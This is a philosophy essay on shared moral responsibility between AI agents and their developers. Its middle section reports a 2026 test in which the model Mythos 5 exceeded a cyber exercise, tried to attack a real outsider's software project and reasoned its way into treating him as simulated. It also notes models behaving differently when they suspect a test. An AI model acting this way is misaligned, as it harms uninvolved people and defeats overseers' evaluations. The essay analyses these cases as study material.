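Writers on machine ethics have a standard reply to arguments from design, which Gudmunsen quotes from Behdadi and Munthe (2020). They say that if being designed is enough to exclude machines, the condition will fail to distinguish machines from human beings. People also owe their characters to things they did not choose, including genes and upbringing. Gudmunsen thinks that Hakli and Mäkelä never properly answer this. They say that autonomy depends on the kind of determination involved, but Fischer agrees with that and still holds Ernie responsible. To exclude designed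 agents, Hakli and Mäkelä have to identify something wrong with those agents' histories that is not also wrong with ours.

Theories that focus on how manipulation overrides an earlier self are not enough, because design does not override one. As *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* points out, such theories offer no defence of Ernie and little defence of the debt-collection agent.

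Training is also much less exact than manipulation in the philosophers' cases. Sally's psychologists gave her a complete copy of Chuck's values. A developer rewards some answers over others and finds out later what the model has learned, as in variant C. This weakens the comparison with manipulation, but imprecision alone does not make an agent autonomous. If Sally's psychologists had been clumsy and given her slightly different murderous values, she would have the same excuse.

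Most systems also cannot revise their values as the soldier's son did. Training adjusts the numbers inside a language model, but those numbers do not normally change during a conversation. A debtor might persuade the agent to drop a threat, but the agent would start the next chat with the same priority on money. An agent would be more like the son if it kept what it learned from such a conversation, or if its developer took its objections into account when retraining it.

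Parents implant values too, starting before a child can consider reasons. If early conditioning were enough to excuse people, nobody would be responsible for anything. But parents do not choose their child's temperament, they compete with teachers, friends and books, and they lose influence as the child gets better at arguing back and eventually leaves home. A developer decides which texts its model learns from and which answers to reward. It can also retrain the model whenever it likes, so its power need not shrink as the model becomes more capable. A closer human parallel to AI training is Pereboom's third case, in which Plum's community rigorously trains him to be selfish.

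Upbringing and training therefore differ mainly in how much control one party has and how long that control lasts. These differences could show that a tightly controlled system is less responsible than an ordinary adult, or not responsible at all, but they do not rule out that some designed systems could be responsible.

### The causal-source test

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias (2017) proposed a more precise test, under which someone is responsible for an action only if its causal source is in their own decision-making. The causal source is the earlier variable with the strongest causal link to the action. Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, distinguish two kinds of causal strength. Suppose X and W are both causes of an outcome Y.

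- X's link to Y is more *reliable* than W's if, with the circumstances held fixed, it predicts Y under a wider range of changes to X than W's link does under changes to W.
- X's link to Y is more *stable* than W's if it predicts Y across a wider range of changes in the circumstances.

Deery and Nahmias illustrate the test with two men who each find a wallet, think it over and keep the $500 inside. Danny was conceived in the ordinary way, but the goddess Diana created Manny so that he would keep the money. Each man would have kept it in rain or snow, but not if a police officer had appeared. Diana, however, would have anticipated the officer and created Manny a little differently so that he still kept the money. Manny's decision and Diana's are equally reliable causes of the theft, but hers is more stable. She is therefore the causal source of Manny's theft, and Manny is not responsible for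 it. Nothing comparable caused Danny's theft, so he can be responsible for it.

We can apply the test to the debt-collection agent by comparing the developer's decision about training with the agent's decision in the chat as possible sources of a threat. In variant A, the developer wanted threats. If the first round of training had failed to produce them, the developer would have added more examples. If debtors had stopped using text chat, it would have trained the agent for phone calls. The developer's decision predicts threats despite either change, whereas even a lost connection could stop an agent that had decided to threaten someone. If the two decisions are equally reliable causes, the developer alone is the source.

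The agent in variant A is then not responsible for the threat, even if it understood what it was doing. Full sharing is therefore impossible because the agent fails a condition that every responsible agent must meet, not because the developer's responsibility leaves none for the agent.

In variant C, the developer wanted a fair collector and would have removed the agent's priority on money if it had noticed the problem. A small change in the unrelated training task might have prevented the threat. The developer's decision is therefore an unstable cause, and the agent's own decision is probably the source. The agent can be responsible if it meets the other conditions. But if we also apply the test to the developer, it is not responsible for the threat. Deery and Nahmias allow ties, in which both parties could be responsible, but variant C does not look like one.

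So the test excuses the agent whose cruelty was planned but not the one whose cruelty was accidental, even though both send the same message for the same reasons. Deery and Nahmias could accept this result, because Manny and Danny also think and act alike.

The verdict also depends on how we describe the event, which is harder to accept. The developer in variant A could make it very likely that some frightened debtor would receive a threat, but it could not ensure that this debtor would receive this particular threat. If we ask what caused this particular threat, the agent's decision may well be the more stable cause. The agent could then be responsible for threatening this debtor but not for threatening a debtor, which makes little sense.

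### The boss and the assassin

Tierney and Glick object to the test with a case in which two people seem plainly responsible. A mafia boss hires an assassin, who decides to poison the victim's dinner on a Thursday evening and does so. The assassin's decision is the more reliable cause, because she could have chosen many other times and methods, and each would have led to the murder. The boss's decision is the more stable cause, because the job gives the assassin a reason to carry on if she catches a cold, and the boss can hire someone else if she fails. If a source has to be at least as strong as every other cause in both reliability and stability, this murder has no source, and neither of them is responsible.

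We could avoid this by assigning responsibility only to the most stable cause, but then only the boss would be responsible. That rule would also give the wrong result when a distracted driver hits a pothole and crashes. The pothole may be a more stable cause of the crash than the driver's distraction, but the driver is still to blame. The developer in variant B is like the driver. It was careless and did not intend any threat, so its decision to skip the tests may not be the most stable cause of the debtor's loss, but that should not clear it of responsibility.

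Tierney and Glick consider two changes that would make both the boss and the assassin responsible. The first counts someone as a source if, in at least one of the two respects, no other cause is stronger. The second lets people be sources to different degrees. The boss's degree does not lower the assassin's, so their responsibility need not add up to a fixed total.

However, both changes also take away Manny's excuse. On the first version, he counts as a source of his theft because his decision is as reliable a cause as Diana's. On the second, he is as much a source of his theft as Danny is of his own. If we revise the test so that the developer and its agent can both be responsible, we can no longer use it to excuse the agent because of its design.

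*Manipulation cases in free will and moral responsibility, part 2* describes a different way to treat responsibility as a matter of degree. It reports that the philosopher Herdova thinks Ernie is Diana's tool, and that being someone's tool can reduce or even remove responsibility. Signs that a person is someone's tool include that the other person intentionally, covertly and without consent ensured that they would act in a certain way, or had an interest in the result. The agent in variant A is largely the developer's tool. In variant C, the developer had an interest in recovering money but did not intend the threat, so the agent is less of a tool and has a weaker excuse.

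### What it would take to design a responsible agent

In the 2023 thesis, Gudmunsen keeps the causal-source test but changes it so that only another agent can take away someone's autonomy. This avoids the risk of excusing the driver because of the pothole. Gudmunsen also defines design narrowly, as giving something a function that explains much of what it does. Breeding a sheepdog may count as design, but changing one gene to protect a child from cancer does not. On this account, designed systems generally lack autonomy because their designers are the source of what they do.

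Gudmunsen thinks the most promising way to create a responsible agent is to let artificial agents evolve in a simulated environment, so that their values come from a long process of selection rather than directly from a designer's plan.

Gudmunsen has since argued more broadly, against Hakli and Mäkelä, that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility, although some theories restrict the designer much more than others. On Frankfurt's theory, the designer would only need to build an agent that had the right capacities and was wholehearted about its desires. On Fischer and Ravizza's, the agent would also have to come to see itself as a fair target for praise and blame, based on its own evidence. The causal-source test is stricter. The designer has to ensure that its own intentions are not the source of what the agent does, which in practice would mean giving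 up much of its control over the agent's values.

A developer that gave up control over an agent's values would still bear responsibility, because it would have chosen to release an agent with unknown values. If the agent then learned to threaten people, the developer and the agent might both be responsible. Companies have good reason to avoid such designs, because most customers want predictable systems.

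### Manipulative designers

Designing someone's values may be wrong even if it leaves that person autonomous. Chomanski (2019), whom Gudmunsen quotes at length, imagines artificial people whose makers give them an overwhelming desire to serve. They can reflect on this desire, and according to some theories they are autonomous. But their makers have left them only one realistic career, without any regard for their ability to reason about how to live. Chomanski calls this manipulative in a sense that goes back to Aristotle, in which a manipulative person is too ready to steer other people's choices.

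Musiał (2022) extends the charge of manipulation to anyone who intentionally designs an artificial person's desires, even if those desires are weak. Parents can persuade and explain, but Musiał thinks a designer cannot respect the reason of someone who does not exist yet. A designer could avoid the charge by choosing the desires at random and giving the artificial person the ability to change them, but this could produce someone who wants to hurt people. Musiał accepts that preventing this would be manipulative, but allows that it might be justified.

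This complaint is about the designer's attitude, so it gives the agent no excuse. If the debt-collection agent were a person, its developer could be blameworthy both for the debtor's loss and for how it treated the agent, and the agent would be no less responsible for the threat. If the agent is not a person and has no rational capacities to disregard, only the charge about the debtor's loss remains. Musiał's point about random desires also shows that avoiding manipulation cannot be a developer's only aim, because a company that gave its debt collector random values out of respect for the agent's freedom would be treating debtors recklessly.

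### Whose values, and for what reasons?

Developers differ on whose values their systems have. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic hopes that Claude will come to see the values described there as its own. Anthropic responds to worries about the origin of these values much as Frankfurt does, writing that everyone's character comes from somewhere and that Claude's actions could still be a coherent expression of who Claude is, one that Claude endorses. But Anthropic recognises that Claude's endorsement of the document is partly a result of training on it, so it does not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the values are right.

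OpenAI puts more weight on what people want. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), it bases its guidance on faithfulness to human intent. Its models should serve what people value, within limits OpenAI sets and under human oversight. The aims are therefore mostly the users' own, although OpenAI still gives the model the value of faithfulness.

Neither company can settle who is responsible by publishing such a document. If Claude did harm while acting on a value it endorsed, a hard-liner might hold Claude responsible, but Anthropic would still have chosen the value and trained Claude to have it. A defender of historical conditions would point out that Beth also endorses her new values, because the brainwashers made sure she would.

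Both companies also want their models to learn why the principles matter. Anthropic, for example, proposes training on documents that discuss its principles and the reasons for them. This is closer to conditioning, and less like education, than it sounds, because an adult can reject a bad argument, while training changes the model whether the argument is good or bad. The same method could teach an AI debt collector that frightened people deserve to lose their money. On a strict historical view, then, putting reasons in the training data does not by itself make the resulting values the model's own.

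Giving a model reasons during training may still change what it can do afterwards. Suppose a developer penalises its agent whenever it mentions arrest. The agent may stop inventing court orders and start telling confused debtors that their children will have to pay. Another developer trains its agent to understand that fear stops people from judging what they owe. If this works, the agent will also drop the lie about the children, and may object when a manager tells it to invent a deadline. It can recognise a moral reason in cases its training never covered, as Fischer and Ravizza require. It can also use that reason to criticise its other priorities, as the soldier's son did.

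## Can an AI system be a responsible party at all?

If a developer does teach its debt-collection agent that a debtor's fear is a reason to stop, and the agent threatens the debtor anyway, the two can share responsibility for the loss only if the agent can be responsible at all. We could assume this in the manipulation cases, where the manipulated party was human, but we can't assume it of a language model.

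*Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) summarises three conditions that the philosopher Christian List has proposed for any responsible agent. The agent must be able to make normative judgements about its options and respond correctly to them, get the information needed for those judgements, and control which option it takes. List thinks that a company can meet the first condition through its compliance department or ethics committee, and he sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not meet all three.

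Sceptics think that AI systems lack something more basic, such as beliefs, a grasp of morality, the ability to act on it, consciousness or the capacity to suffer. (The objection that designed values excuse an agent is separate, and would apply even to a system that had all of these.)

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Something can cause harm without acting, as a falling roof tile does when it kills someone. On the standard philosophical account, an event is an intentional action if beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way. By that standard, the debt-collection agent acted only if something in it amounts to wanting the money and believing that a threat would get it.

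In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) examines large language models and reinforcement learning systems and concludes that existing AI systems have no mental states under either of two theories. According to interpretivism, something has beliefs if it behaves as we would expect a believer to. According to representationalism, it must have internal representations of what it believes. Semler reached this conclusion in January 2025, before the newest systems existed.

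List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, suggests a more practical approach, inspired by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We should ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives and control what it does. It doesn't matter whether its algorithm is deterministic or whether we can predict its behavior. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* (2025), the philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela applied similar criteria to two agents built on language models and found that generative AI meets them all.

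The debt-collection agent fits List's approach well. Saying that it wants the money and thinks the debtor is scared enough to pay helps us predict its next message, whereas a list of its internal calculations would be useless to almost anyone. A sceptic can answer that we explain a chess computer's moves in the same way without supposing that it really wants to win. The strength of this objection depends on whether we think wanting something requires more than behaving in the right patterns.

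*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a critique of List, finds an ambiguity in this view and raises the problem of "algorithmic responsibility evasion". A company might well try to avoid blame by describing its system as free, but this defence would fail because any responsibility the system had would not reduce the company's.

A bigger limitation is that free will in List's sense doesn't require moral understanding. A four-year-old who takes her brother's cake has an aim and alternatives, and controls her hand, but we don't hold her morally responsible. Martela seems to recognise this limitation, since the university's headline says we need to give AI "a moral compass".

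### Grasping moral reasons

Young children can act but do not yet have the moral concepts that responsibility requires. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) suggests that having a concept takes more than using a word correctly. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute. Someone with moral concepts should be able to tell a moral rule from a convention.

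A moral agent must also treat moral facts as reasons. In Semler's example, Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would hurt nobody. He might notice that the injury is morally relevant without counting it against the short route, so recognizing a moral fact and treating it as a reason are separate abilities. Moral understanding further requires being able to follow an explanation of why an act is wrong, explain it in one's own words and reach the right conclusion about a similar case.

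Language models seem to do much of this. Most can explain why it is wrong to frighten a confused person into paying money they don't owe. Semler's thesis nevertheless finds only a minimal level of moral competence in existing systems. Semler also distinguishes between agents whose acts can be morally wrong and agents who can be responsible for what they do. A system of the first kind could wrong the confused person without deserving blame, but Semler doesn't think existing systems have reached even that stage.

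Some philosophers think that trying to build ethics into machines is misguided. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that the attempt presupposes a flawed understanding of what ethics is. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, whom Semler discusses, argue that nobody can program moral deliberation because no set of rules captures morality. Semler replies that a machine need not follow a rulebook. Language models support this reply, because they learn from an enormous number of examples how people use moral ideas. But a system that learns this way might become good at talking about right and wrong without that talk much affecting what it does.

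### Recognising a reason and reacting to it

Fischer and Ravizza's test is stricter about recognising reasons (receptivity) than about acting on them (reactivity). A security incident in 2026 shows how much the two capacities can differ in a language model.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, set Anthropic's model Mythos 5 an exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the model internet access, and the test ran without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI reports in *Investigating alignment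 failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst case in a simulation. During long tasks, a model works from summaries of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the attack. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside its task. When allowed to continue with all 16 added, it still attacked in every run.

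This looks like recognising a reason without reacting to it. But when the researchers also added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it held back in 22 of 25 runs, though this may only show that it responds to orders. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) describes replays run by Anthropic that give better evidence that the model reacts to reasons. When Anthropic's researchers put a warning about harm to real people into the model's notes before the attack had begun, its chance of attacking fell from 83 to 13 per cent. But once the attack was under way, the model stopped of its own accord in only 2 per cent of replays, or 5 per cent when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the people were real. Anthropic calls this "momentum", because the model's own progress notes seemed to convince it that it was on the right track.

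If Fischer and Ravizza are right that a process able to react to one sufficient reason can react to any, the early warning shows that Mythos 5 could also have stopped halfway. Critics who find this too lenient could cite Mythos 5 themselves. A model that heeds a warning at the start may be unable to heed it later, just as a drinker may be able to refuse the first glass but not the sixth. We might then trace the model's responsibility back to the start, but only if it could have foreseen that stopping would be hard.

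It is also unclear whether the model recognised the harm while attacking. Among the models that attacked in these replays, between 11 and 57 per cent of attacking runs included explicit reasoning about real-world harm, depending on the model. Fischer and Ravizza assess the process that actually produced the act, and answering a question about a task may involve a different process from carrying it out. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have worked less well for long, difficult tasks than for direct questions. If so, one process may have recognised the harm without affecting what the model did, while another produced the attack without recognising the harm, and neither process would pass the test.

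Mythos 5 also often concluded that the maintainer was part of the simulation, sometimes for very poor reasons. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a project file meant for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable, and they regard this as evidence of "motivated reasoning". A person who talked himself into a convenient belief would have a weak excuse, because he should have thought more honestly. We can say the same of Mythos 5 only if it was able to reason better at the time, and these experiments don't settle that. The experiments also rely heavily on what the model wrote about itself, which may not reveal what caused its behaviour.

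Newer Anthropic models attacked less often. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which it attempted to attack an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
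|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low attack rate does not by itself show that a model responds to moral reasons. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, but mostly because of practical obstacles, and a burglar who goes home because the door is locked deserves no credit for it. Opus 5.5 has a better claim, since it mainly gave harm or the limits of its task as its reason. However, the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement this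 explains. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test is like a debt collector that drops its threats when a supervisor is reading. (GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for another reason. In 89 per cent of its runs, it stated that the results it was getting from its tools were fabricated.)

### Consciousness

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that algorithms are not moral agents. The argument would apply even to a later model that recognised an attack would hurt someone and stopped for that reason, without suspecting a test. Véliz regards algorithms as a kind of functional moral zombie. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a conscious person but has no experiences. According to Véliz, you can't understand what it means to inflict pain unless you know from experience what pain is. You don't need to have felt every kind of pain,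 but you need some sense of what pleasure and pain are. Véliz accepts that an algorithm can have a list of "values" with a number for the importance of each, but argues that because it feels nothing, it doesn't value anything and so can't act for moral reasons.

Semler argues that moral agency does not require consciousness in this sense, because many beliefs and intentions don't feel like anything. For example, someone might take her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but having that belief doesn't feel like anything.

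Pain is a harder case, but Semler points out that we mostly think about other people's pain from the outside. We know that they want it to stop and that causing it is bad. We can understand that it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although we have no idea what its suffering is like. Feeling sad now and then isn't enough to know what depression is like, either. Semler then imagines a zombie that has harmed somebody, can explain why this was wrong and offers to compensate the victim. It isn't clear why we should excuse the zombie just because it doesn't know how being hurt feels.

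Véliz could accept all the examples about people, since everyone in them has felt some pain or pleasure. Semler admits this, and also admits that nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness. The argument therefore ends by shifting the burden of proof to Véliz, who has to explain why a little experience of pain would provide an understanding that no amount of other knowledge about pain could.

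One answer is that feelings make us care. Véliz writes that imagining the pleasure or pain our actions might cause motivates us. A being with no feelings could know that a threat would terrify the debtor and still not care. Semler replies that a desire is a state that works with beliefs to produce action, with or without feeling, so a machine could want other people to do well. Whether Semler is right depends on whether something that does everything a desire does is a desire. If it is, consciousness makes it easier for humans to be moral but is not essential to morality.

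Psychopaths may be the closest human comparison to the debt-collection agent, since they can be good at working out what others feel without sharing the feeling. Some philosophers conclude that psychopaths are not moral agents. Semler suggests that they may just be bad moral agents, or that if they are not moral agents, poor rational self-control may be the reason. On that view, we should ask whether the agent could have stopped itself, not whether it felt anything for the debtor. Semler accepts that this will not convince philosophers who base responsibility on emotions such as guilt and resentment.

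### Being punishable

Someone can be responsible for harm even if nobody can punish them. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow argued that a machine cannot be responsible because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. But Gogoshin cites Angela Smith's distinction between the conditions for being blameworthy and the conditions for actively blaming someone. A murderer who dies before the police find him is responsible, although nobody can punish him. Sparrow could answer that the murderer was at least the kind of being that can suffer. Suppose that, before he planned the killing, a brain injury had left him unable to suffer but had not affected his judgement or his control. Punishing him might be pointless, but he would still be responsible for the murder.

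Blame works differently on something that feels nothing. Gogoshin discusses the view that blame is appropriate only for someone who can feel guilty and make amends. A robot might say the right words, but it could not feel guilty, so forgiving it would make little sense. The debtor might reasonably feel cheated by a fluent apology from the debt-collection agent. Gogoshin replies that we often fail to get satisfaction from people too, for example when severe addiction or mental illness affects how they can respond. Engineers could also build robots that learn from our disapproval, though with present language models the developer would usually have to retrain the model.

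In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that only humans should be accountable for what government offices do. They argue that accountability depends on people responding to penalties, which people do partly because they can suffer. Prison, for instance, takes away part of a limited life. Schmitz and Bryson also warn against "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility disappears because nobody is sure about a machine's moral status. They blame these on bad design decisions, and think that institutions can and should use AI systems without giving them moral status.

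This is sensible advice for institutions, but it doesn't show that an AI system could never be morally responsible. An office could hold its staff fully to account even if one of its systems was also responsible for a mistake. (Whether the law should treat AI systems as persons is a further question.)

### Rule-abiding machines

Gogoshin would admit some robots to the moral community without requiring them to act for moral reasons. Like Strawson, Gogoshin starts from how people actually hold one another responsible. We can't see other people's reasons, so we mostly react to their behaviour. Someone who helps a stranger to impress onlookers will probably get the same thanks as someone who helps out of kindness. We also use praise and disapproval to teach children to follow moral rules before they understand them.

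Gogoshin concludes that, in practice, being responsible requires only the capacity to behave reliably in line with moral norms. A robot with that capacity would be responsible enough to belong to the moral community. It would still lack moral autonomy, the ability to act because of moral reasons themselves, which Gogoshin thinks is necessary for responsibility in the deepest sense. Gogoshin suspects that many people in that community also lack moral autonomy.

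Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that makes people responsible. By the same standard, the debt-collection agent in variant A is not responsible, because it threatens frightened people whenever that seems likely to work. An agent that behaved well in every chat but one might be responsible for its single threat. So the more thoroughly a developer trained its agent to be cruel, the less responsible the agent would be. A community can reasonably require its members to be reliable, but reliability is a poor guide to who is to blame for a particular act.

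Daniel Tigard, whose view Gogoshin also describes, holds that an agent can be responsible in some ways but not in others. An act may reflect the agent's character, judgements or regard for other people, and each supports a different kind of responsibility. This view suits language models because their abilities are uneven. The threat might reflect the debt-collection agent's priorities even if the agent is incapable of regard for anyone. We could then attribute the threat to the agent and criticise its priorities, but we could not fault it for showing the debtor no regard.

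### Weights, a running instance or a character

Even if an AI system meets all the conditions, we still have to say what the responsible party is. The model that threatened the debtor could be the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), one running instance, or the character that appears in its conversations.

The weights are a poor candidate for the responsible party. They do nothing until a computer runs them, and one set of weights can produce thousands of conversations at once. They also contained no information about this debtor, so they didn't meet the knowledge condition.

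The instance in the chat did have that information. It processed the debtor's fear, considered a threat and wrote one. Since control and knowledge concern what an agent could do and know at the time, the instance seems the best candidate for responsibility for the threat. But it may no longer exist when the debtor complains. The developer can start another chat with the same weights, but the new instance will have no information about the threat unless someone provides it.

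It can also be hard to say where one instance ends and another begins. Mythos 5 worked from summaries of its earlier work, and continued the attack from summaries that researchers had edited. If each summary starts a new instance, the instance that attacked may have inherited its plan from an earlier one. Its position would be like that of a night nurse working from the day nurse's notes. She is responsible for what she does, but she has an excuse if the notes were misleading and she had no reason to doubt them.

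A character can outlast any single chat. Anthropic wants the values in its constitution to appear in every conversation with Claude, and to carry over from one version of the model to the next. If we call an AI system callous, its character seems the right thing to criticise. But a character has to be reasonably consistent. Mythos 5 often answered questions as though it thought the attack was wrong, and then attacked. A human hypocrite has one body and one continuous memory, so we know that the same person said one thing and did another. Separate chats usually share no memory, so if the debt-collection agent threatens one debtor and reassures the next, it is hard to say whether this is one unreliable character or two different ones.

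The instance could be responsible at most for what happens in its own chat, since it doesn't know about or control the other instances. The developer's responsibility extends much further. In variants A and B, the developer is responsible for every threat that its training leads any instance to make.

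## How people assign responsibility among system, developer and user

Most jurors and newspaper readers who hear that an AI system threatened the debtor will blame somebody without asking whether the weights, an instance or a character made the threat. Psychologists have run experiments on whom people blame in cases like this, and on whether blaming one party makes them blame another less.

### The hacked bank

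*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with online participants from Britain and the United States. Participants read a short story in which a widely used AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank and causes millions of dollars in losses. They gave each party separate ratings, from 0 to 100, for how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen them. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without that party.

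In Study 1, 50 people read that a user called Henry Brown had asked an AI system to "generate money quickly", and that the system had decided by itself to rob a bank. Their average blame ratings were 78.4 for the AI and 45 for Brown. When they explained their ratings, they mentioned intent and foreseeability most often, followed by the system's autonomy and its violation of a norm.

Study 2 varied how much the system decided. When Brown told it to break into the accounts, participants rated his blame at 86.7 and the AI's at 47.4. When he asked only for money, they blamed the AI more than Brown. In a third version, he asked for nothing. He told the system that he hoped to raise funds for a political campaign, and it concluded that money would increase its own influence and robbed the bank. The ratings were almost the same as when he had asked for money. Brown still received 49.4, about half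 the scale, although he seems to have done little to deserve it. Participants may have thought he should have known not to confide in the system, or they may have been reluctant to give the only human in the story a low score.

Study 3 swapped the roles, so the AI told Brown to make money quickly and Brown decided to hack the bank. Brown's blame rating was about 94, roughly 20 points higher than the AI's had been for the same decision. The AI's rating for its vague request was about 26, compared with about 50 for Brown when he made the request. So people blame an AI system for choosing a crime, but they blame a human in the same position more. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see AI systems as less autonomous. Earlier findings are mixed. In studies of self-driving vehicles that Carro and Lagnado cite, people blamed the humans less than the systems, but in a study set in agriculture,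 people blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation that made the same decision.

### Adding a developer

Study 4 recruited 160 people and added the company that developed the system to the scenario. In one version, Brown ordered the hacking, and the developer had found in testing that the system could suggest ways to attack banks but released it anyway to stay ahead of competitors. In the other version, Brown asked only for money, and the developer had skipped tests that could have revealed the problem. The table gives the average blame ratings from this study and the two earlier ones in which the AI did the hacking.

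| Story | User | AI system | Developer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: user asks for money | 45.0 | 78.4 | – | 123.4 |
| Study 2: user orders the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 | – | 134.1 |
| Study 2: user asks for money | 49.7 | 73.7 | – | 123.4 |
| Study 2: user only mentions his plans | 49.4 | 73.2 | – | 122.6 |
| Study 4: user orders the hacking, developer ignored its test results | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 | 214.5 |
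| Study 4: user asks for money, developer tested too little | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 | 187.1 |

Participants blamed the developer heavily in both versions, and its two ratings did not differ significantly. They apparently did not think a company could excuse itself by failing to find out what its system would do. That view counts against the developer in variant B and fits what Zimmerman's critics say about ignorance as an excuse. The comparison is confounded, though, because only one of the two stories also had a criminal user.

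When Brown ordered the hacking, participants thought the losses would still have been fairly likely without him (58.8 out of 100) but much less likely without the AI (23.8). Yet they blamed him far more than the AI. His intentions seem to have mattered more to them than whether he made the difference, which makes it hard to derive blame from a count of counterfactual changes.

The developer's presence also seemed to reduce Brown's blame when he had asked only for money. His rating was 13 points lower than in Study 2, while the AI's did not fall significantly. Carro and Lagnado conclude that a new human actor affects how people judge other humans but not how they judge the AI. The evidence for this is thin, because the two studies used different people, the fall in Brown's rating was only just significant, and a direct test did not show that his rating had changed more than the AI's. Study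 4 also changed the story, leaving out Brown's political campaign and adding that he went grocery shopping while the system worked. The story in Study 1 is a closer match. Brown's rating there was 45, less than nine points higher than in Study 4, and a difference that small could easily be chance in groups of this size.

The developer in these stories tested too little or released its system recklessly, but did not train it to pursue money at any cost. The ratings therefore measure how people judge negligence, not how they judge a company that trains a harmful motive into its system.

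### When someone else supplies the motive

Experiments about manipulated people come closer to that question. In Phillips and Shaw's *Manipulating morality*, 78 people read about a government that destroys farm machinery and food stores. Hungry workers then raid a village, steal its food and kill innocent people. In one version the government causes the shortage on purpose so that the workers will attack, and in the other it does so by accident. The workers know nothing of any plan and are equally hungry in both versions. Yet agreement that they deserved blame averaged 4.35 when the government had planned the attack and 5.32 when it had not.

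In a second experiment the government always planned an attack, but in one version the workers raided a different village from the one it intended. Participants blamed the workers slightly more in that version (4.27 against 3.89). That difference is hard to defend, since killing people in one village is no worse than killing people in the other. Many people evidently feel that a planner's intentions affect the responsibility of the person carrying out the plan, even when that person has never heard of it. Fischer doubted that Diana's intentions could affect Ernie's responsibility in this way.

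Phillips and Shaw think this is because participants saw the workers as under the government's control. In a later experiment, when the manipulator had intended the act, people agreed more strongly that it had "made" the other party act, but they did not think the situation had put more pressure on that party. This resembles the way Manny is excused under Deery and Nahmias's causal-source test.

The government changed the workers' circumstances without altering their minds. Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, compared manipulating people's circumstances with manipulating their minds. In one of their six stories, a tourist at the top of a Manhattan skyscraper wants to kill Cedric, who is having breakfast in the street below. The tourist drops a pill into the coffee of a businessman at Cedric's table. The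 drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone, so he deliberately knocks the table into Cedric, who falls and dies. In the comparison story, the tourist drops a nut instead, knowing that the businessman would rather kill Cedric than be scalded by the splash. In both stories, the tourist wants Cedric dead and the businessman intends to kill him.

Participants rated each man's responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7 that combined moral responsibility, blame, free will and causation. The averages across the six stories were as follows.

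| How the manipulator works | Manipulator | Killer |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the killer's circumstances | 5.90 | 5.42 |
| Implants the desire to kill | 6.50 | 3.63 |

When the manipulator changed only the circumstances, people held both him and the killer highly responsible. When he implanted the desire, the killer's responsibility rating fell below the midpoint of the scale, but not to the bottom. Murray and Lombrozo attribute the drop to "bypassing", giving someone a motive without going through that person's normal reasoning and ways of forming desires.

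Their other experiments separated bypassing from milder kinds of influence. Whether the first person was a human or an animal made no significant difference to the second person's rating, nor did whether a human had foreseen what the second person would do. Intending the second person's action made a small difference, and bypassing the second person's reasoning made a much larger one. If people judged AI systems the same way, they would excuse the debt-collection agent more in variant A, where the developer wanted threats, than in variant B, where the developer could merely have foreseen them.

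But the drug overrides how the businessman normally comes to want things, whereas training gives a language model its first values. Some people may see training as the most thorough kind of bypassing, and others as more like growing up. To test this directly, researchers could give people the three variants of the debt-collection story, keeping the threat the same, and ask them to rate the developer's and the agent's responsibility separately.

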